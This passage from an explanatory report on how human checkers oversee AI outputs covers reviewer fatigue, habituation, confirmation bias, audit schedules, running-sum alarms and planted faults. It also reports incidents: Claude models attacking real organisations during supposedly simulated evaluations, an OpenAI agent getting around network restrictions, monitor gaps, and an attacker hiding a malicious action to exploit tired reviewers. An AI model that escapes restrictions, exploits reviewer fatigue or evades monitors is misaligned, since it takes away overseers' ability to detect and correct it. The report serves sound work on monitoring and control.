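Each doubling of the team adds only 2.6 years, while each halving of the growth rate roughly doubles the time. This matters for escalation and repair, where the work grows with the number of outputs, but matters little for a random audit that estimates one overall fault rate. Naito calls the limit an uncalibrated hypothesis and developed it for institutions, such as patent offices, that can't control what outsiders submit. A company that runs its own AI system can also slow it down.

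### Fatigue and the inverted U

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026) models a reviewer who tires. It uses 125 actions a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files. Its author labelled 83 of them dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should be blocked. An AI guard scores each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions scoring at or above a threshold go to a human reviewer, and the rest go ahead.

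The model assumes that the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, k − K))

Here *k* is the action's place in the reviewer's queue and *K* is the reviewer's capacity, counted in reviews. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 reviews. The probability of catching a danger then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays at 20% after that.

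| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous actions can get through because the guard never escalates them or because a tired reviewer approves them. Escalating more actions reduces the guard's misses but pushes later actions further down the queue. Suppose the guard adds one harmless action to the front of a long queue. Every later action moves back one place, so in effect, the other actions lose a fully reliable review and gain one that catches only 20% of dangers. If two thirds of those actions are dangerous, an average of about half an extra dangerous action gets through. Safety therefore follows an inverted U, rising with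 the escalation rate at first and then falling.

The risk scores came from rules and a real language model, but the fatigue curve that produces the inverted U was assumed rather than measured in people. Fresh reviewers were also assumed never to err, which is optimistic. The best shares of 64% and 72% come from a set in which two thirds of the actions were dangerous, so they give little guidance for a stream in which only 2% are faulty.

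The same curve can illustrate what happens when one person does all 400 weekly checks in the running example, or 80 a day. The table shows the average probability of catching a fault, assuming people recover fully overnight.

| Capacity per day | One person, 80 checks | Two people, 40 checks each | Four people, 20 checks each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 checks | 50% | 77% | 95% |
| 25 checks | 65% | 94% | 100% |
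| 50 checks | 88% | 100% | 100% |

If real fatigue looks anything like this, four people who each spend two hours a day on checks would do much better than one full-time checker. But operators don't know how much their checkers can do before quality falls, and the amount probably depends on the work.

Attackers can also exploit fatigue. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, an attacker hid one malicious action among routine ones. With a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. With a guard that escalated 26%, the attack's success rate stayed at zero until about 100 routine actions, then rose too.

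*Oversight Has a Capacity* also reports moderate agreement on which of the 125 actions are risky, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.52. A language model played all three raters: a cautious persona, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The kappa therefore reflects how much a model's verdicts depend on the attitude it is told to adopt, and agreement among people could be higher or lower.

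### Do reviewers become less careful with experience?

In field data, reviewers approved more AI-written code as they gained experience with it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. They submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The table compares the first and last tenths of their reviews.

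| | First tenth | Last tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Splitting each person's reviews into an early and a late half gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

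Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, with people inspecting less after many uneventful reviews. But the agents may instead have earned more trust by writing better code, since their developers updated them during the period. Pull requests stayed about the same size, but size is a poor measure of quality. In the same repositories, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. This makes it unlikely that reviewers became more lenient in general, but it fits both habituation to AI code and earned trust.

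Yu and colleagues' main argument for habituation is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But a reviewer who finds fewer problems has less to comment on, however carefully they read. The time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

The behaviour clearly changed, but the cause is unknown. To decide between the explanations, one would need to know whether the later approvals let through more faults, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality.

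### What attentive people miss

People also miss errors when they are not tired and know they are being tested. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who supervised or checked an AI agent that uses a web browser.

In the first study, participants worked with the agent on live tasks. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price, so it estimated one. Participants noticed this in three of the six but still didn't get the right answer.

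The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's finished work. Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

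For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the full record of the agent's work. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
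| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display helped them find errors faster, but it didn't help them find more, and it seems to have made them more confident in their mistakes. These figures are all rough because the study had only 12 participants. If checkers in the running example missed faults at the same rate, they would find only about four faults in a random audit that covered eight.

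Half of the answers in this test were wrong, but only one output in 50 is faulty in a random audit of the running example. Checkers who rarely see a fault may do worse, and Naito cites earlier research showing that people disproportionately miss rare errors.

### Confirmation bias

More time for research doesn't necessarily help someone who has already seen the AI's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. For every question, participants went through the same steps:

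1. They stated how likely they thought each answer was.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.
3. They stated their probabilities again.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities.

After the research, participants were on average more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to distinguish the two. Many said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as support for its answer. In difficult fields, though, a layperson can easily miss evidence against the answer.

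Half of the participants also received research questions written by the AI to help them check its answer. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, and neither group did better than the AI alone. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), an extended version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues report on ten more people who answered the questions without seeing the AI's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two outscored all 106 people in the main experiment, and two did worse than almost all of the 106. Participants who saw the AI's answers probably scored so similarly because they mostly followed the AI. The group of ten is small, but the variation in their scores suggests that operators should test their checkers'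 accuracy and choose the best ones.

The experiment used laypeople and an old model, so experts on familiar material may well do better. But the participants had more than three times the six minutes per check assumed in the running example. At 20 minutes per check, one person could do only 120 checks a week.

### When people check too rarely

People who rarely do or check the work may lose the ability to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, yet they must step in on the hardest cases.

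The loss matters because a human check is most useful when the person knows something that the AI doesn't. A 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those conversations and found that, on factual questions, participants who talked to the model longer were right less often. They suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. That strategy works less well as models come to know more, or if people come to know less.

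Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this loss is already happening and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research on loss of skill and vigilance under automation, reports from software developers who feel distant from the code they review, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

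Much of this evidence, such as brain connectivity during essay writing and developers' reports of feeling distant, doesn't directly measure how well people spot faults. Much of the cited research also concerns people who use AI for their own work, not people who check a small sample of its outputs. A direct test would follow checkers for months and regularly measure how many known faults they find. Skill loss is a plausible danger, but this evidence doesn't show how quickly skill fades or how many checks would preserve it.

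Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They argue that judging a web page is much easier than following an agent through many steps, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first argument seems stronger because it would hold even if AI progress slowed.

Each person needs to do enough checks to keep their skill, but not so many that they tire. If 20 people shared the 400 random checks in the running example, nobody would tire, but each would see a fault only about once every two and a half weeks. If the checks were instead split evenly between flagged and passed outputs, each person would see about two faults a week, which might preserve more skill for the same effort.

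### Remedies and whether anyone has tested them

Researchers have proposed many remedies for these problems and tested few. The table covers the studies in this section.

| Remedy | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading arguments for both answers | Randomised experiment with 192 people | No clear gain overall, but better accuracy when the AI was wrong |
| Research questions written by the AI | Randomised experiment with 106 people | No gain |
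| A clearer display of the agent's work | Comparison with 12 people | Somewhat faster, no clear gain in accuracy |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Everyone in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments did this, so there was no comparison | Unknown |
| Rotation, breaks, second readings, planted faults and unaided practice | None in these studies | Unknown |

The most encouraging result comes from the 192-person experiment in the extended version of Recchia and colleagues' paper. Participants discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5, and half first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Those who read the arguments were right on 73% of questions and the others on 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, however, those who had read the arguments did clearly better. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be repeated. A checker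 could similarly read a case for passing an output and a case for flagging it, although each check would take longer.

Offering money did not solve the problem. In the same experiment, telling participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning strategies had no measurable effect. In the later experiment, 39 participants earned $15 for each right answer, but their confidence in wrong AI answers still rose after they did research.

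Judging first is meant to stop people from anchoring on the AI's view. A checker in an oversight panel could form a view before seeing the AI reviewers' verdicts, or before seeing the output itself. Hiding the verdicts is easy, especially if flagged and passed outputs arrive in one unlabelled queue. But Recchia and colleagues' participants became too confident in the answer they were checking, and a checker has to read that answer. The closest equivalent would be to work out what a good reply should contain before reading the AI's, which takes longer. Judging first also doesn't fully prevent overconfidence, since the participants did so and still became more confident in wrong answers.

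Yu et al. and Mitchell et al. both propose rotating reviewers so that no one reviews AI work for too long. This makes sense if experience makes reviewers careless, but if approvals rose because reviewers had learned which code to trust, rotation would waste that knowledge. New reviewers also bring their own standards, so scores may shift for reasons unrelated to the AI.

A second reading can catch faults the first one missed, but it leaves time to check fewer outputs. Two people who each catch 54% of faults would together catch 79% if their misses were independent. In the same hours, though, they could check only 200 outputs instead of 400, so they would find about three of the 2,000 weekly faults instead of four. Second readings are therefore better for testing the checkers than for finding more faults. They test very little when the outputs are random, because rereading 40 of the 400 outputs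 checked each week would cover less than one fault on average.

Planted faults measure a checker's accuracy more directly, because the operator knows how many there are. If 20 of the 400 weekly checks contained a planted fault and the checker found 14, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Four such weeks would narrow the margin of error to about ten percentage points, if the planted faults were as hard to spot as real ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to misses with a break, a change of task or retraining, but warn that employers could use such monitoring to judge employees' performance.

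## Running the scheme: a worked schedule, warning signs and current practice

The earlier results are enough to plan a schedule for the running example, in which people can check 400 of 100,000 weekly outputs. The illustrative schedule below uses the AI reviewers from earlier sections, which correctly judge 95% of good outputs and 70% of faulty ones. Each week they flag 6,300 outputs and pass 93,700, of which 600 are faulty.

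### A weekly schedule

The operator first has to decide how many missed faults to tolerate. Suppose the limit is 1% of passed outputs, or about 940 missed faults a week, and the operator wants to find out quickly if the share reaches 2%. At present 0.64% of passed outputs are faulty, which is within the limit.

People then spend 300 checks on a random audit of passed outputs and 100 on escalated ones.

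| | Random audit | Escalation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs to draw from | 93,700 passed | 6,300 flagged |
| Checks per week | 300 | 100 |
| Faults found in an average week | 2 | 22 |
| Outputs that each checked one stands for | 312 | 63 |

This nearly matches the most precise division calculated earlier, provided the operator draws the 100 escalated outputs at random from all the flagged ones. If a few flags point to much greater harm, people can check all of those.

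Nobody has time to check the other 6,200 flagged outputs, so they go back to the AI system for another attempt. Netflix does this with its recommendation texts, according to *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*. Its LLM judge returns a rejected text with a reason, and the system drops the text after three failed retries. Over 75% of texts eventually pass.

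Retries also give a bad output more chances to pass review. If all four versions of a reply are faulty and the reviewers have an independent 30% chance of missing the fault each time, there is a 76% chance that one will pass. Outputs that passed only after a retry should therefore have their own share of the random audit. Netflix samples them separately.

If 300 audits in a week find no faults, the rule of three still allows a fault rate of up to 1% among passed outputs, or nearly 1,000 missed faults. An average week's audits find two misses, so the upper bound is even higher. At the current rate, people would need about seven weeks of audits to show with 95% confidence that the reviewers are within the limit (13 misses in 2,100 audits give an upper bound of 0.98%).

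The interval formula implies that a weekly interval suits this example if a week of drift costs the operator about as much as the 40 hours of checking. People can spread the checks over the week, doing 60 audits and 20 escalations a day, preferably with several people sharing the work to limit fatigue.

### Extra checks after a change

Some events should trigger an extra round of checks immediately, because a weekly sample reacts slowly to a sudden change.

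| Event | Extra checks |
| --- | --- |
| New model behind an AI reviewer | Run the old and new versions on the same stored outputs, then audit 300 outputs that the new version passed |
| New prompt for an AI reviewer | The same, with outputs that nobody used when writing the prompt |
| New version of the reviewed system | Audit 300 passed outputs from the new version |
| New kind of output, or a new rule for judging outputs | Audit 300 passed outputs of the affected kind |
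| Serious fault found in use or at another company | Search past outputs for the same fault |

New kinds of output are the easiest to overlook. If one makes up 1% of the stream, the regular audit includes about three examples a week and would take almost two years to reach 300. Each extra round of 300 takes 30 hours, so the operator must add people in those weeks or postpone the change.

The last event in the table happened at Anthropic in 2026. Claude models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to be simulated. In a critical letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar wrote that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

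Anthropic later found that that review had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents. A random audit can fail in the same way as the earlier review if the list of outputs it samples from is incomplete.

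### A running-sum alarm

One week's audit can't reliably show whether the miss rate has doubled. At the tolerated rate of 1%, people find three misses on average in a week's 300 audits, but six or more in about one week in 12. At 2%, they find six on average, but three or fewer in about one week in seven.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, combines the evidence from successive weeks. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954 for quality control in factories. Each week, the operator adds the number of misses to a running sum and subtracts a fixed amount *k*. If the result is below zero, the sum restarts at zero:

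new sum = max(0, old sum + misses − k)

The operator acts when the sum exceeds a threshold. Without the reset at zero, a long good period would build up a large negative sum and hide a later deterioration.

The value of *k* lies between the tolerated count and the count to be detected. If misses follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, a count of *x* is 2^x × e^(−3) times as likely with an average of six as with an average of three. This ratio equals 1 when

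x = (6 − 3) / ln(6/3) = 4.33

With *k* = 4.33, the sum therefore rises in weeks that fit the higher rate better and falls in weeks that fit the lower rate better. The table shows an example with a threshold of 5.

| Week | Misses in 300 audits | Misses − 4.33 | Running sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | −1.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | +0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 7 | +2.67 | 3.34 |
| 4 | 6 | +1.67 | 5.01 |

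The sum barely crosses the threshold in week four. None of the four counts would be very unusual on its own, since even seven or more misses would occur about once in 30 weeks at the tolerated rate. A single very bad week can still trigger the alarm, because ten misses raise the sum from zero to 5.67.

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real problem. The averages in this table are approximate.

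| Threshold | Time between false alarms at 3 misses a week | Delay after a rise to 6 misses a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 41 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| 5 | 3 years | 3.8 weeks |
| 7 | 12 years | 4.9 weeks |

Raising the threshold by one roughly doubles the time between false alarms and delays a real alarm by a little over half a week. If the miss rate doubles, about 940 additional faults get through each week until the alarm sounds, for a total of about 3,600 with a threshold of 5.

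A simpler rule is to act whenever a single week has eight or more misses. This rule takes about as long as the running sum to detect the doubled rate, but it raises a false alarm every 84 weeks, about twice as often.

After one of the events in the previous table, the operator can start the sum at 2.5 instead of zero. James Lucas and Ronald Crosier proposed this "head start" in 1982. If the event doubled the miss rate, the alarm then comes after about two and a half weeks on average. If it did no harm, the sum usually falls back to zero soon.

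A smaller deterioration can easily go undetected. If the average rises from three misses to four, it is still below 4.33, so the sum does not tend to grow. An operator who cares about such a rise needs a smaller *k* and more audits.

The alarm also depends on the auditors. If misses in the sample double from three to six but tired auditors notice only half, they still report three and the alarm doesn't go off. An unusually low count can therefore be a warning sign too. If two misses are expected each week, three weeks in a row with none would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

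### Warning signs

One warning sign is rising agreement among the AI reviewers while their audited accuracy falls, which suggests that they increasingly make the same mistakes. The operator should plot both figures together, but audited accuracy is noisy. If people found eight misses in one four-week period and 16 in the next, there would be a 7.6% chance of at least 16 of the 24 misses falling in the second period even with no real change.

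Planted faults reveal changes in the reviewers' accuracy sooner and more clearly. AI reviewers can easily read extra outputs, so an operator could add 100 outputs with known faults to the stream each week and remove them before anyone uses them. This would measure the reviewers' accuracy on planted faults to within about nine percentage points. A fall from 70% to 50% would usually be visible within a week.

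The running sum would probably not detect the same fall for a long time. If the reviewers caught only half of the 2,000 weekly faults, people would find an average of 3.2 of the 1,000 misses each week, which is just above the tolerated rate and well below 4.33. But planted faults can't replace the audit, because they include only the kinds of fault someone has already thought of.

Planted faults can also show that a monitor isn't running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting intended for internal use turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging, and flagged traffic never reached a reviewer. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the affected period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. A planted request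 that should have raised a flag would have revealed the failure. Without one, an operator who saw no flags from these contractors might have concluded that they asked nothing dangerous.

The number of human overrides, where a person reverses the AI reviewers' verdict, can fall to almost zero. In the schedule, 78% of flags are false alarms, so people should override about 78 of the 100 flags they check each week. A much lower number could mean that the reviewers have improved or that people have started approving whatever the reviewers decide.

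The number of flags helps distinguish these explanations. If the reviewers now flagged only real faults, they would flag at most 2,000 outputs a week instead of 6,300. If the number of flags hasn't changed and people agree with nearly all of them, either the system has become much worse or people have stopped judging for themselves.

AI advice can strongly influence people in such decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which each participant's AI agent secretly favoured one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. The agents' contribution to that figure depends on how often people would have chosen the same option anyway. The report, from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems and their monitors, recommends measuring how often people reject proposals that contain a deliberate flaw.

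A growing queue is another warning sign. Pistillo and colleagues propose tracking three delays: from an AI agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix. In one incident at OpenAI, an AI agent got around network restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. A weekly audit would be far too slow for harm of this kind, so the operator would also need a monitor that can block actions immediately.

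Finally, faults that turn up in use show where the checks failed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies examine these faults and record how much human and AI review each had received. They rank this as the most laborious of their oversight measures. It works only after a fault has got through, but it can uncover problems that every reviewer and planted test missed.

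The quality of the final outputs is a poor substitute for these signs, because corrections can mask a weakening system.

### What to do after an alarm

The operator can recalibrate the reviewers, restrict the system's permitted work or check more outputs. The best response depends on what people find when they examine the missed faults.

Recalibration makes sense if the faults share a cause that the operator understands. In the refund example, the reviewers need the new policy in their instructions, and people then have to test those instructions on fresh outputs.

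If the cause is unknown or the faults could do serious harm, restricting what the system may do is safer. Suppose refund replies make up 2% of the stream, or 2,000 a week. Checking them all would take 200 hours a week, so the operator would probably have to stop the system from answering refund questions for a while.

More checks help when the operator isn't sure that anything has changed. Doubling the audits to 600 a week and adjusting the running-sum alarm's settings to suit would roughly halve the alarm's delay. The extra audits would take another 30 hours a week and wouldn't repair anything by themselves.

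Anthropic combined these responses after its incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused higher-risk training environments for models it had not yet released. During the pause, which lasted several weeks, it built a classifier to monitor those environments. It then resumed most of the training but kept some environments closed until people could review them. It also extended its monitoring of past activity to most other internal use of its AI agents.

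Outputs that the reviewers passed before the alarm may still be in use. In the four-week example, there are about 375,000 of them, far too many for people to check. The operator could have the corrected reviewers check them again and have people audit a sample of the results.

A flag is useful only if the response removes the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response removed it.

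The study looked only at failed runs, so it leaves out any in which a flag led to a successful repair, and its figures don't show how often flags help. A language model did the annotation, although its labels for where errors began mostly matched earlier human ones.

The study is more informative about the kind of repair needed. Returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the error was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Similarly, an operator who corrects faulty outputs but leaves the reviewers' instructions unchanged will probably see the same faults again.

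### What companies have disclosed

Netflix's practice comes closest to the schedule above. During its online tests, the system produced hundreds of thousands of texts a week. People reviewed a weekly sample of about 300, drawn from texts that passed immediately, passed after revision or were dropped by the system. At least three people rated each sampled text, and their majority verdict served as the reference.

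Netflix then scored both the judge and the individual raters against that majority. The judge's score may differ from the average rater's by up to two standard deviations. This margin grows in weeks when the texts are hard and people disagree more, so a difficult sample doesn't automatically count against the judge.

This comparison gives the raters an advantage, because each rater helps determine the majority verdict and the judge doesn't. A standard deviation from only three raters is also very imprecise, so the limit may move considerably from week to week by chance.

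The judge stayed within that limit throughout the five-week test, so Netflix has not yet had to respond to drift in live operation. If the judge crossed the limit and triggered an alert, Netflix would retune the judge's instructions, have people approve the new version and keep the old one as a fallback.

Reading the samples was useful even without an alert. People noticed, for example, comparisons between stand-up comedy specials that shared superficial tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Other texts met every formal criterion but were still confusing. These problems may not affect the judge's accuracy score, because the criteria are incomplete. When a pattern recurred, experts revised the guidelines for both the human raters and the judge.

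Anthropic's human review covers a much smaller share of activity. Researchers review about 50 trajectories a week, according to accounts of its August 2026 Risk Report by Pistillo and colleagues and the blog ai.rud.is (2026). A trajectory is the record of an AI agent's actions in one task. AI monitors flag suspicious trajectories, further AI steps filter and summarise the flags, and researchers read what remains.

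Pistillo and colleagues combine this figure with figures from another Anthropic publication, which reports that the monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two per thousand. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read about one in every one to two million. The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and assumes that both publications describe the same monitoring.

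Even checking fifty random unflagged transcripts a week would reveal little about the misconduct that the monitors miss. If people did this for a year and found nothing, up to 0.12% of transcripts could still contain misconduct, or about 58,000 a week in a stream of 50 million. For rare and serious misconduct, planted cases seem a much better use of the time.

Companies have begun to run such tests on their AI monitors. Apollo Research planted failures of varying severity in real agent records to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review the flags. They quote Anthropic as saying it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarisation and human review steps, and note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

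Other industries already test people in this way. US airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose correct results they don't know. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people may be more careful when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate normal performance.

Anthropic says people almost always review flagged transcripts within a week, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. The shorter delay follows the same principle as extra checks after a change. A sudden increase in flags would be harder to handle. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years, although the company could presumably assign more people in an emergency.

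According to ai.rud.is, the monitors also don't cover all of Anthropic's agent activity, and there are simple ways to disable them. The public version of the risk report leaves out the details. Anthropic had already reported in April that it found errors in its monitoring and evaluation processes while developing Claude Mythos Preview. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk at that model's level of ability, but that the same standard would be inadequate for more capable models.

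OpenAI discloses less about human review. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from its published figures that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding trajectories went to further review. The monitors cover most of the settings in which OpenAI uses its models.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that an AI reviewer examines every pull request inside OpenAI. By October 2025 it also handled more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. The reviewer comments on possible errors, and the person responsible decides what to do.

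OpenAI deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more errors so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. The aim is to post comments for which this value is high:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm does another ten minutes' worth of damage. A comment is then worth posting if it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. If checking takes 20 minutes, the threshold rises to 43%. When people's time is scarce, a reviewer tuned this way fails to report more real errors, so a review with no comments is weaker evidence that the work is free of them.

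Authors changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of its comments on those written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. These rates suggest many comments are useful, but they don't measure what the reviewer misses. OpenAI tested detection on errors people had already identified, which leaves out errors nobody has noticed.

The coding agent and the reviewer are the same model given different tasks, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues found the reviewer similarly effective on human-written and AI-written code in deployment, but its detection of known errors fell faster on AI-written code when it used less computing effort. They also report fewer later bug fixes, without giving figures, and warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee. A random human audit of pull requests that received no comments would test more directly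 what the reviewer misses.

As mentioned earlier, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* claims that there is no documented case of frontier AI labs using scalable oversight protocols in production. The Netflix disclosure is not a counterexample, because the claim covers only companies that develop the most advanced models. The Anthropic and OpenAI disclosures may be counterexamples, depending on what counts as using such a protocol in production.

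Both companies clearly practise scalable oversight in the broad sense of making effective use of limited human oversight, since their AI monitors select the few records that people read. The claim is more plausible for methods such as debate or a chain of overseers, which are designed to supervise systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. None of the disclosures above describes a company relying on one of these methods.

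### Auditing people's understanding

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes a different kind of check, which tests whether people understand the AI-assisted work for which they are responsible. It works as follows:

1. An independent auditor selects an important piece of research or development, such as a change to a training method or a completed experiment.
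2. The people responsible explain it in a meeting, without help from AI. At least one of them must understand each key aspect.
3. The auditor grades their understanding. They need to know the design, the implementation and the process thoroughly and to be familiar with the main results. They don't have to explain the inner workings of a model better than the field as a whole can.
4. If they fail, they must stop developing the work and hold back every release that depends on it until they have fixed the problem.
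5. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its permission to release anything and must withdraw affected releases.

The format resembles the oral defence of a thesis. One audit can cover hundreds of code changes because it examines a piece of work with a single purpose. According to the paper, people would study their AI-written work more carefully if they might have to explain it. It cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked automated advice more thoroughly.

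The proposal responds to signs that people at AI companies are reading less of what their systems produce. The paper quotes an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. Its analysis of leading open-source AI projects found that code volume rose while human review comments per line fell. As with the pull-request reviews discussed earlier, fewer comments don't prove that people understand less.

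The 400-check schedule assumes that people can recognise a fault when they see one, and comprehension audits could help with this weakness. They would also reveal a team that approves AI work without understanding it, even if the work is correct. But a team can understand its work thoroughly and still overlook a fault, so these audits can't measure how many faults get through.

The same sampling arithmetic applies to the audits. If auditors chose pieces of work at random, about 30 passed audits in a row would show with 95% confidence that people lacked adequate understanding of fewer than 10% of all the pieces. Auditors who pick only the most important work would learn more about that work but couldn't extend the result to the rest. The paper proposes the audits, and no company is known to have adopted them.
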